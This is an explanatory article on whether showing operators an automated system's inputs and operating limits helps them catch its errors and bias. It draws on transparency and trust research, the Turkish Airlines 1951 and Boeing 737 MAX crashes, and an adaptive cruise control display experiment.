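# Showing operators an automated system's inputs and operating limits: does it help them detect errors and bias?

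## What operators can be shown and how it could help

An operator supervises an automated system or decides whether to follow its advice, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, a doctor reading a program's suggested diagnosis, or a caseworker looking at a risk score. Employers and lawmakers commonly rely on operators to catch the system's mistakes. Whether they can depends partly on what they are shown. One long-standing proposal is to show them the data the system uses, including the values it received for the decision at hand (input transparency). A related proposal is to show them the conditions or built-in limits beyond which the system performs worse or cannot act at all (its operating constraints).

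*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes a robot that combines satellite imagery with ground sensor readings to work out where emergency zones are likely to be. An operator who knows this can take over more of the robot's navigation by hand if they learn that the ground sensor network has been compromised. Lyons, of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, offered this as an illustration and had not tested it. Few studies at the time had examined how transparency affects the joint performance of people and robots.

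The operator in this example needs to know both that the robot's navigation depends on ground sensors and that those sensors are unreliable. Knowing how the robot works provides only the first fact, so the operator has to learn about the sensor problem from another source. An operator who knew only how the robot worked would have no reason to step in, and one who knew only about the sensor problem might not realise that it affected the robot.

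### Kinds of input and kinds of limit

The operator knows one of this robot's dependencies, meaning that a given function of the system relies on a given data source. Suppose the screen also showed the data values, including a ground sensor reading of forty degrees in a valley that lies under snow in the satellite picture. The operator would need no outside information to suspect that sensor. Dependencies mostly stay the same from one decision to the next, so an operator can learn them once, in training, but values change and somebody has to look at them every time.

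In machine learning, "input" can also mean the data from which the system learned. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues treat the origin, variety and recency of training data as a separate form of transparency, and suggest that developers could describe them in release notes. Operators might learn from such notes where the system is likely to fit badly, but not that a sensor broke this morning. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US scientific academies on human-AI teamwork, mainly in military settings, gives the example of a system that has learned one adversary's tactics and will do poorly against another.

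Constraints also come in several kinds, some easier than others for an operator to spot without help. Some come from the environment. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot whose sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains, and another that has to climb to avoid hostile fire and senses less well from the new altitude. An operator can often see mountains or weather directly, but not necessarily how they affect the sensors. Other constraints are built into the machine. If a cruise control has a maximum braking force, that limit applies even on a dry, sunny road, and the driver may not discover it until the car needs to brake harder. A system's intended scope is also a constraint. Software designed to find bleeding in adults' head scans may return an ordinary-looking result for a child, with no sign that it wasn't designed for children.

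All of this differs from an explanation, which describes how the system got from its inputs to its output. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which helps people understand in real time what a system is doing, from explanation, which looks back at the reasoning behind an action or recommendation. The committee expected explanations to help mostly between decisions, by improving people's general understanding of the system, because operators under time pressure can rarely absorb them. In practice the two overlap, as in a list of the five inputs that most influenced a score. But an operator who sees every input may still not know how the system weighs them, and a persuasive explanation may not mention that one of the inputs is a week old.

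Operators can also be shown a confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right in the present case, or a reliability figure, which is the share of cases in which it is right, usually averaged over many. Researchers before Lyons had sometimes used the word "transparency" for reliability information alone. Operators can't tell from either number what might have gone wrong. If the system computes its confidence score from the same readings as its advice, a faulty sensor can distort both. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence on whether confidence scores help people oversee a system as inconsistent. In an early experiment that the National Academies describe, Endsley and Kiris (1994) presented confidence as percentages, bars, rankings or simple categories. The advice did not significantly improve performance, and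 most of the formats made people slower.

### Situation awareness and trust

The case for showing inputs and limits rests largely on situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who later chaired the National Academies committee, defined its three levels in 1988 as perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator of Lyons's robot would reach all three by knowing that the ground sensors are unsound, understanding that the robot's map of emergency zones is partly based on them, and foreseeing that the robot will head for the wrong valley.

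Lyons sorts what a robot should convey to people into four "models". The intentional model covers its purpose, and the task model covers its current goals, progress and capabilities. The analytical model covers the principles by which it reaches decisions, and includes the satellite-and-sensor example. The environment model covers terrain, weather, hostility and time pressure, and the limits these impose. The boundaries between the models are loose. Lyons puts the robot that does badly in mountains under the task model and the robot that does badly at altitude under the environment model, although an operator would use the two warnings in the same way.

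A better-known scheme is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). At level 1 the operator sees the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account when planning. Level 3 adds predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty about both. Although the numbering resembles Endsley's, her levels describe a person's knowledge and each builds on the one below, whereas the SAT levels describe what a display shows, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough in an emergency.

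Input transparency does not fit neatly into the SAT model, because a raw sensor value is not a goal, a reason or a prediction. Level 2 of the model also combines constraints with reasoning, so an experiment that adds "level 2" to a screen cannot show which of the two caused an effect. The list in *Comments on AI Framework* (Endsley, 2022), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, is closer to the proposal. It includes the system's perceptions of relevant facts about the world, its interpretation of them, and its capabilities and limitations in the current context. The National Academies likewise cite Endsley and the psychologist Christopher Wickens on the value of showing the raw data behind an assessment, so that people can better understand the system's limits or biases. The committee saw good support for transparent displays in general, but noted that the kinds of information varied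 widely between studies.

A second body of theory concerns trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because switching it on takes too long. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and they measure reliance by counting how often people follow the system or leave it in control. People tend to misuse a system when they trust it more than its capabilities justify. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. When people trust good automation too little, they leave it unused, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

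Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and a system's capability. An overall match is not enough, because capability changes. Lee and See therefore add further terms. The most relevant to constraints is temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. An operator who trusts a search robot moderately everywhere may be well calibrated on average but too wary on the plain and too relaxed in the mountains. Information about constraints ought to correct this mismatch.

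Lee and See name three bases for such trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether the current use falls within that. A reliability figure describes performance. Dependencies fall mostly under process, and intended scope under purpose.

Operators who see more of a system should not necessarily trust it more. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since someone who discovers that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. Lyons cites an experiment in which people used an imperfect tool to find targets in pictures of woodland. Their trust recovered faster after the tool's mistakes if they had learned why it made them. Lyons counts this as better calibration, and it may well be, but a faster recovery of trust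 is not evidence that anyone found more of the tool's errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. In their discussion of overreliance, Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of error that it leads to. These are errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows the system despite signs that it is wrong.

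The National Academies argue that people who see a system's advice first do not check it independently. They anchor on the recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. The person and the system then work in series, so the system's errors carry into the person's decision. This undermines the usual purpose of human oversight, which is to add a second, independent check, because two checkers who fail for unrelated reasons will seldom fail on the same case. The committee cites studies in which people whose system was wrong were 30–60% more likely to err than people with no advice. In one experiment, air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft. In other experiments, automation highlighted possible targets in a scene, and people tended to choose the highlighted object even when it was wrong and to overlook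 targets that were not highlighted.

Showing operators the inputs gives them something to examine other than the recommendation, which is a necessary first step toward disagreeing with it. But if the inputs appear on the same screen at the same time as the recommendation, an operator who has already anchored on the recommendation may only look through them for support. How the system presents its advice also seems to matter. The committee describes a study of helicopter route planning by Friesen and colleagues (2021), in which pilots tended to follow a single suggested path even when better ones were available. When a display showed constraints and several possible paths, they picked the best route more often. The study suggests that a display can leave people more room to think for themselves, but it only indirectly supports showing a system's own limits, because the constraints belonged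 to the flight and not to the software.

A better display cannot address every cause of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that psychologists trace the bias to individual, motivational, organisational and contextual factors as well as to design. For example, a reviewer who must clear a quota of cases by the end of the day has a reason to accept the system's advice, however good the display is.

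### When a disclosure can reveal errors

A disclosure can help operators detect errors only if the system's error rate varies with what is disclosed. Knowing that a system reads satellite images will not help anyone spot its errors if it errs as often with clear images as with cloudy ones. For a displayed value, the error rate must differ between plausible readings and odd ones. For a dependency, it must differ between times when the source is sound and times when it is not, and for a constraint, between cases within the limit and cases beyond it. Designers could measure these differences before designing a display. Human factors researchers have not studied them much. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier work compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with these systems.

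Systematic bias, meaning error that recurs for a particular group or condition, meets this requirement by definition. So does bias as Endsley broadly defines it, where a system's rules or training lead to recommendations that do not generalise to the wider class of situations in which people use it. This definition covers racial and gender bias, as well as a system built around only one adversary's tactics. Disclosure might therefore help operators detect bias, but they have to know which group or condition is affected and in which direction the error runs. Diagnosis software that performs worse for one group of patients may display the same kinds of input for everyone. The National Academies judged that such biases may often be hidden from users. An isolated mistake that is not tied to any condition is even harder to detect, unless a displayed value looks wrong.

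The operator must also notice the disclosure, interpret it and act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break these steps down further in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Operators need access to the relevant cue in time, and they must detect it among everything else on the screen. They must then judge correctly how likely and how serious the problem is. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and a feasible intervention must exist. The operator of Lyons's robot meets all these conditions, largely because Lyons constructed the example that way. Without manual control of the navigation, the same knowledge would make no difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that transparency guarantees neither meaningful understanding nor reliable intervention.

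Either the system or its operator also has to detect when the system has crossed a limit. Lyons's mountain example assumes a robot that can recognise mountainous terrain and warn that its sensors are weaker there. Many systems cannot do this, and the National Academies single out for research the cases in which an AI system is near its limits and cannot recognise it. The operator then has to recognise the problem from general knowledge of where the system fails, which is one reason for training. Holder and colleagues recommend that users experience a system's limitations before they meet them on the job, and complain that trainers often use data on which the system performs well. Some researchers doubt that people in fast military operations can evaluate a system in the moment at all, and would provide most of the information about the system in briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards.

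### A worked example

Suppose a system judges 1,000 cases. In 800 of them conditions are clear, and it errs in 5%, or 40 cases. In the other 200 conditions are degraded, perhaps by rain on a camera or a missing reading, and it errs in 30%, or 60 cases. The system is therefore 90% reliable overall, but 60% of its errors fall in the degraded fifth of cases. Assume that an operator working unaided is right 80% of the time, in both clear and degraded conditions, and whether the system is right or wrong. To override the system means to set its answer aside and use one's own.

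| What the operator does | System errors put right | Right answers spoiled | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system always | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides in degraded cases only | 48 | 28 | 920 |
| Overrides a random fifth of cases | 16 | 36 | 880 |
| Overrides always | 80 | 180 | 800 |

An operator who knows only the reliability figure should never override the system, since it is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%. One who can also tell degraded cases from clear ones reaches 92%, a modest improvement on the better of the system or a person alone. Of the 80 errors that remain in 1,000 cases, 40 are the system's errors in clear conditions, which a warning about degraded conditions could not expose. In another 28, the operator replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the last 12, the operator was right to distrust the system but also got the answer wrong, an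 outcome that Chen and colleagues list separately in their table of ways to use automation.

The bottom row shows why a count of caught errors can mislead. The operator who always overrides corrects 80 of the system's 100 errors, far more than anyone else in the table, but has the worst overall result because he or she also changes 180 correct answers to wrong ones. If a display made people suspicious of all advice, it would look very successful in an experiment that contained only wrong advice.

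The operators in the two middle rows both override 200 cases, but the one who goes by conditions rejects 60% of the system's wrong outputs and about 16% of its right ones, while the one who picks at random rejects 20% of each. Only the operator who goes by conditions shows discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Always overriding involves no discrimination, since it rejects 100% of both. The random row also shows what happens when a disclosure fails the condition for help. If the system erred in 10% of cases whatever the conditions, an operator who overrode it in the rain would finish with 880.

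Psychologists formalize this distinction with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how far apart good and bad outputs look to the overseer, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting an output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and varied how much detail each recommendation came with about how it had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but with more detail, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. These overseers were machines, so the figures are not direct evidence about people, but they show how far a criterion can move while the share of errors caught barely changes.

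Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the distinction to divide losses into two parts. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree, because when they agree nobody can tell whether the person followed it. They then compare the person's actual result with the best result possible given the available information, and with the best result possible for someone who had the same level of reliance but chose perfectly in which disagreements to follow the system. The gap between these two best results is reliance loss, which comes from following the system too much or too little overall. The remaining gap, down to the actual result, is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

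In the worked example, the best possible result is 920 if the operator can go only by conditions. The operator who always overrides falls 120 short, all of it reliance loss. The one who overrides a random fifth falls 40 short. If each case is a question with two possible answers, about 34 of the 40 are discrimination loss. The other 6 are reliance loss, because a random fifth of the cases contains fewer disagreements than the degraded fifth. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments, they found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

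Guo and colleagues also set a floor, which is the better of what the system and the person would achieve alone. Here the floor is 900 right answers in 1,000, so knowing the conditions can add at most 20. Even that gain depends on the operator's skill, because the system is right in 70% of degraded cases and overriding it there helps only if the operator is right more often. Rain that blurs a camera may well hamper a person too, and an operator who has already seen wrong advice may judge less well than one working unaided. An operator who is right in 65% of degraded cases would get 890 right answers by overriding the system in all of them, 10 fewer than by always following it.

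## Turkish Airlines 1951 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul lost speed on its approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, stalled, and crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. One of the aircraft's two radio altimeters had been giving a false height, and the pilots had noticed. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a different kind of sensor failed. In all three crashes, an automatic function acted on one faulty sensor while a working one on the other side of the aircraft gave the correct value.

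### How flight 1951 lost its speed

A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. On the 737-800, the left altimeter supplies the captain's display and the right one supplies the first officer's. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, also uses the left altimeter and switches to the right one only if the left system detects a fault in itself. According to the Dutch Safety Board's official accident report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet during the approach but labelled it as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it.

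Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle. It enters this mode, called "retard flare", when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. The false height reading met the first condition at 2,000 feet. The crew unknowingly met the last one by selecting a mode that descends at a fixed rate. The right autopilot had the correct height from the right altimeter and kept following the descent path to the runway. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose further and further to maintain lift.

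The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was flying, and a third "safety" pilot was observing. The Board's transcript and flight data give this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:16:52 | After a false landing gear warning, the captain remarks "radio altimeter" |
| 10:22:53 | The first officer tries to engage the left autopilot as well as the right, without success |
| By 10:24:23 | The crew starts down from 2,000 feet; the autothrottle cuts thrust to idle |
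| 10:24:36 | The safety pilot reports a radio altimeter failure and the captain acknowledges it |
| 10:25:04 | The captain calls out 1,000 feet |
| 10:25:19 | The crew begins the landing checklist |
| 10:25:23 | Speed drops below the selected 144 knots, at about 750 feet |
| 10:25:47 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall, at about 460 feet |
| 10:25:56 | The throttles go fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled |

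The captain's display showed a height of −8 feet while the first officer's showed the true height, and neither showed a fault flag. When the autothrottle changed mode, the word RETARD appeared on both displays. Shortly before the stall warning, the box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed. Most of the other odd signs suggested different problems. A horn that warns of landing with the wheels up had sounded several times, at first when the aircraft was thousands of feet up, and the steering guidance bars vanished from the captain's screen. The Board found that only the word RETARD indicated that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode.

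Even that word was ambiguous, because the 737 shows the same label in an ordinary descent at idle thrust, as Dekker (2009) points out in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board. The crew also wanted idle thrust at the time, because air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the normal descent path and had to lose height and speed together.

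### Knowing the value but not the dependency

The pilots could see the false value, and two of them spoke about the altimeter. But they did not know that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter whichever autopilot was in use. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the fault but could not work out what it meant for the engines.

Neither the Board nor Dekker found this dependency in the pilots' manuals or training. The information the manuals did contain would have misled a crew whatever its intentions. With the right autopilot engaged, the right-hand flight computer controls the flight path using the right altimeter, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that a fault in the left altimeter did not matter. Dekker suggests that the crew may have set up the cockpit to protect the automation from the faulty altimeter. The evidence that they did so deliberately is weak, because Turkish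 Airlines used the right autopilot whenever the first officer was flying, and six minutes after the captain's remark the first officer tried to engage the left one as well.

Boeing had published part of the missing information, but not in the pilots' manual. In 2004 it added an instruction to its Dispatch Deviation Guide, which crews consult before take-off if something is already broken. The instruction was not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing if a radio altimeter did not work. The crew of flight 1951 knew of no fault at departure, so they had no reason to open the guide. Boeing's fault-finding manual for mechanics listed altimeter faults as a possible cause of landing gear warnings, but the pilots' manual did not connect the two.

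The fault flag would not have filled this gap. It appears when the left altimeter system detects its own failure, which the autothrottle can handle without the pilots by switching to the right altimeter. On Flight 1951 the failure went undetected, so the pilots received no warning even though the autothrottle could not handle it without them.

### A function the pilots had not heard of

The 737 MAX crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS is part of a system that improves the aircraft's pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a review for the US aviation regulator. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and an aircraft stalls if that angle grows too large. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal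 tail to push the nose down.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight computers that took turns controlling pitch. According to the pilots' website Code7700, each computer had access to the other side's data, but its design prevented it from using that data. A single false angle reading could therefore trigger MCAS.

This happened to Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* traces the repeated dives to a software mistake. MCAS reset whenever the pilots corrected the trim, so it could push the nose down again after each correction. It should have reset only after the angle of attack had returned to normal. The crew went through 24 of these cycles before they lost control.

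The Lion Air pilots knew less about their aircraft's automation than the crew of flight 1951, who at least knew that they had an autothrottle. Indonesian investigators, quoted in The Independent, found that neither the manuals nor pilot training contained information about MCAS, which made it difficult to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedures. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) also reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

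The aircraft should also have had an AOA DISAGREE alert for cases where the two sensors gave different angles. Boeing's software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines had not bought. Because of this problem, the Indonesian investigators recommended that Boeing and the FAA make sure that delivered aircraft have their intended functions, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

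With a working alert, the Lion Air pilots would have been in roughly the same position as the Turkish Airlines pilots. They would have known that a sensor was wrong, but not that MCAS relied on it. They would also have had to notice the alert among other warnings, because the false angle set off the stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differ. The alert might have been more useful to mechanics. The same sensor, a second-hand unit that nobody had tested properly, had malfunctioned on the previous day's flight, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. If a pilot's report had mentioned AOA DISAGREE, the mechanics would have had a better idea where to look.

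### Would disclosure have prevented the accidents?

The case for disclosure is stronger for flight 1951 than for the MAX. More than seven minutes passed between the captain's remark about the altimeter and the autothrottle cutting the thrust. If the captain had known of the dependency and had a simple rule, such as switching off the autothrottle when the altimeters disagree, he would have had time to apply it. Pilots know how to set thrust by hand, so following the rule unnecessarily would have meant little more than extra work. They would have done so fairly often, though, since the Board found false heights on 148 of this aircraft's previous 1,143 flights, or about one in eight.

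Boeing gave the Dutch Safety Board three reasons for not turning its pre-flight instruction into an in-flight checklist. It said that a checklist has to start from a readily identifiable failure, and this fault came without an alert. It also said that following the instruction in flight would take away a working function unnecessarily, and that aircraft within one airline's fleet might respond differently to the same fault. The pilots did identify the failure from the displayed value, which weakens the first reason. The differences between aircraft were a real obstacle. After the accident, Boeing informed crews that the autothrottle used the left altimeter on "some 737s", and Dekker objects that pilots cannot know whether they are flying one of them. Maintenance staff told the Board that they did not know the difference between the two series of 737-800s that Turkish Airlines operated. The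 Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the warning, but held that Boeing should have informed pilots in 2004, for instance through a bulletin.

Other crews recovered from the same fault, apparently without understanding it. Two days before the accident, on the same aircraft, the autothrottle closed the throttles during an approach to London Heathrow. The crew disengaged it after four seconds and pushed the throttles forward by hand. The next day, near Damascus, the autothrottle stayed in the wrong mode for 94 seconds before the crew switched it off. They then switched it back on, which suggests that they had not found the cause, and ten seconds later it closed the throttles again. They landed safely. ATSB's *Avionics system event* (2010), an Australian investigation, describes a similar failure on another 737-800 at Sydney in April 2009, where the pilot corrected the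 throttles immediately. A crew could recover by noticing the loss of thrust or speed, without knowing which sensor had failed.

Nobody on flight 1951 noticed the falling speed in time. Under the airline's rules the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the engines were at idle, the speed was too high, the flaps were not in their landing position and the landing checklist was unfinished, but they continued. While the speed was falling below the selected value, both pilots were working through the checklist and the safety pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin. The Board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor speed and pitch, and had then responded incorrectly to the stall warning. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back to idle. The crew did not apply full thrust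 until nine seconds after the warning. Simulator tests indicated that they could have saved the aircraft by applying it at once.

Dekker puts more weight on how hard the problem was to see. For about 70 seconds the aircraft descended and slowed as the crew expected. After that, they had to notice that it had not stopped slowing. Research on cockpits suggests that people are poor at noticing when something has not happened, and Dekker criticises Boeing's advice after the accident for, in effect, telling pilots to watch more closely a machine that could still fail in the same way. This does not contradict the Board's finding that the crew should have abandoned the approach. Both accounts suggest that a fact learned in training would have been hard to recall and apply in the last minute, when the crew was busiest. That knowledge would have helped most at 10:16, when the captain first remarked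 on the altimeter.

The second MAX accident is a more direct test because Boeing and the FAA had told pilots more by then. Boeing informed pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash and issued procedures for a sensor failure, according to the unsigned web account *Lion Air Flight 610*. The FAA changed the operating procedures in an emergency directive but judged the aircraft still fit to fly. On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed immediately after take-off. The false data triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilot lost control, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022). All 157 people on board died.

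The crew knew enough to switch off the electric trim, which was the prescribed way to stop MCAS. But this remedy was unworkable at the speed they had reached, because they could not move the tail by turning the trim wheel by hand. MCAS acted again after the electric trim came back on.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing and described the dive as unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2023) complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation concluded that pilot performance played a greater role than the design. If they are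 right, better training might have saved the flight. On either view, what Boeing and the FAA had already told pilots was not enough.

On the day before the Lion Air crash, a crew that knew nothing of MCAS survived its activation on the same aircraft, after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them resolve the problem. These flights show that disclosure was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, but they are too few, and their circumstances too different, to estimate how much it improves the odds.

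### Informing pilots or changing the software

Boeing and the regulators took both approaches, although the altimeter comparison software predates the Amsterdam accident:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| **737-800** | |
| Bulletin of March 2009 about the left altimeter and the autothrottle | Informs pilots, and asks them to monitor their instruments carefully |
| Extra training scenarios with false radio heights, from December 2009 | Informs pilots |
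| Software that compares the two altimeters, on new aircraft from 2006 | Reduces the need to inform them |
| **737 MAX** | |
| New manuals and MCAS training, including simulator sessions | Informs pilots |
| AOA DISAGREE alert active on every aircraft | Informs pilots |
| MCAS acts only if both sensors agree | Removes most of the need to inform them |
| MCAS acts only once per false reading, and pilots can override it with the control column | Limits the harm if the other safeguards fail |

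The US Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) says that the FAA required the simulator training before airlines could fly the MAX again. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* adds that the alert now works whatever options the airline has bought, and that operators must test the angle-of-attack sensors after repairs. Boeing announced the new limits on MCAS in its response to the Lion Air report, and said the software changes would prevent the conditions of that accident from recurring.

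After the software changes, a false angle reading from one sensor no longer makes MCAS push the nose down, so the crew does not have to diagnose a dive while several alarms are sounding. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so the safe response is usually to switch the function off. This works well for MCAS because, as Leeham News notes, the aircraft can fly without it. It would work much less well for a function the aircraft needs, and it offers no protection if both sensors give the same wrong value. The limits on how often and how strongly MCAS can act are a second safeguard.

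The 737-800 already had a partial redesign before the Amsterdam accident. From 2006, new aircraft came with software that allowed the retard flare mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. Regulators did not make the software mandatory, and it did not run on about 1,200 aircraft with an older autothrottle, including the one that crashed. In 2004, Boeing had reviewed two incidents in which false heights triggered the mode in flight. It decided that they posed no safety problem, partly because it thought pilots had enough warnings to step in, although it had not told them where the error came from.

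In tests after the accident, the Dutch Safety Board found that the newer autothrottle sometimes used heights that the altimeter had labelled as unusable, and that the comparison could not always prevent the unwanted mode. When the Board reported in 2010, Boeing was still looking into a similar check for the older autothrottle. Pilots of aircraft with the older system still needed to know that a wrong height on the captain's display could cut the engines to idle.

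## Cruise control that displays its limits

Drivers, like the crew of flight 1951, sometimes supervise automation that they only partly understand. One example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or, behind slower traffic, at a set following distance. It relies on a radar and can use only part of the car's braking power. In an experiment by Nilsson (1995), drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to step in because they believed the cruise control would handle it. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a dashboard display that shows how close the system is to its limits.

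### Two ways to fail

The researchers used a driving simulator at the University of Iowa and modelled the cruise control on that of a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. The system stayed 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, or drove at 55 miles per hour if the radar detected no car. It could brake at up to 0.28 g, which slows the car by about 10 km/h every second.

In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked about three times as hard as that for up to a second. The cruise control then braked as hard as it could, but the gap still shrank. In heavy rain, the radar lost the car ahead for up to about five seconds at a time, and the cruise control sped up as if the road were clear. The braking limit is built into the machine, while the radar failures come from the environment.

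### How the display works

The display is a single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Three quantities move it:

| Quantity | Formula | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | distance to the car ahead ÷ own speed | Sinks as headway shrinks |
| Inverse time to collision | (own speed − speed of the car ahead) ÷ distance | Grows taller as a collision gets nearer |
| Range rate | own speed − speed of the car ahead | Grows wider as the closing speed rises |

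Time headway is the number of seconds the driver would take to reach the current position of the car ahead. Time to collision is how long the two cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds. While the driver is catching up or keeping pace, the displayed shape is a triangle pointing down, like a yield sign. When the car ahead pulls away, the bottom point widens into an edge to form a trapezoid, which is meant to look harmless.

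A dashed line near the bottom of the screen marks a headway of about 1.5 seconds. Other dashed lines form an open triangle that shows how hard the cruise control can brake. If the shape grows past these lines, sideways or vertically, the system has reached its braking limit of 0.28 g.

Suppose a driver doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) comes up behind a car doing 20, and neither driver brakes for four seconds. The car ahead then slows to 12 metres per second within one second, while the driver behind stays at 25.

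| Time | Distance | Time headway | Range rate | Inverse time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 m | 2.0 s | 5 m/s | 0.10 per second | 0.03 g |
| 4 seconds | 30 m | 1.2 s | 5 m/s | 0.17 per second | 0.04 g |
| 5 seconds | 21 m | 0.8 s | 13 m/s | 0.62 per second | 0.41 g |

The last column gives the steady braking that would just avoid a collision if the car ahead slowed no further. It equals half the product of range rate and inverse time to collision, so a triangle that is both wide and tall means the car must brake hard. During the first four seconds, the triangle sinks below the headway line and gets a little taller, but gentle braking would still be enough. A second later, it is much wider and taller. The car now needs to brake at 0.41 g, but the cruise control can supply only 0.28 g, so the driver has to brake.

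The display signals radar trouble differently. As the rain gets heavier, the shape fades from bright yellow to light grey. When the radar loses the car ahead, the shape freezes until the signal returns, then jumps to its new position. The driver therefore sees the values the system is using as well as its limits, so the display is also an example of input transparency.

### The experiment

Twenty-four drivers aged 25 to 40 each made four 20-minute drives. They controlled their speed manually in two drives and were free to switch the cruise control on and off in the other two. One drive of each kind had periods of heavy traffic and the other had periods of rain. Some drivers had the display in all four drives and the rest never had it. All drivers earned a bonus for staying 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. While driving, they also listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions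 about them.

A driver who kept the cruise control on would experience 44 failures per drive. The smallest were barely perceptible, and the largest cut the headway to about 0.9 seconds if the driver did nothing.

All participants learned beforehand that the cruise control could brake at no more than 0.28 g. The researchers pointed out the dashed lines to the display group but did not explain what the lines meant or which quantities moved the shape. The experiment therefore compared people who only knew the braking limit with people who could also watch the system approach it.

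### Results in traffic

Without the display, drivers took longer to brake as the failures got bigger. Drivers with the display braked sooner, and about equally fast whatever the size of the failure (p = .017 for the difference in pattern). When they braked, they were still about 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and they braked more often at every level of failure. They had no collisions, while the drivers without the display had five (p = .025). That test treats the collisions as independent, so it overstates the evidence for a difference if one or two drivers had most of them.

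The display does not seem to have worked by making drivers warier of cruise control in general. Outside the failures, drivers had it on for about two-thirds of the time in the traffic drives, with no significant difference between the groups. More braking during failures, without less use at other times, is what we would expect if the display helped drivers tell when they could rely on cruise control. But with so few drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in use.

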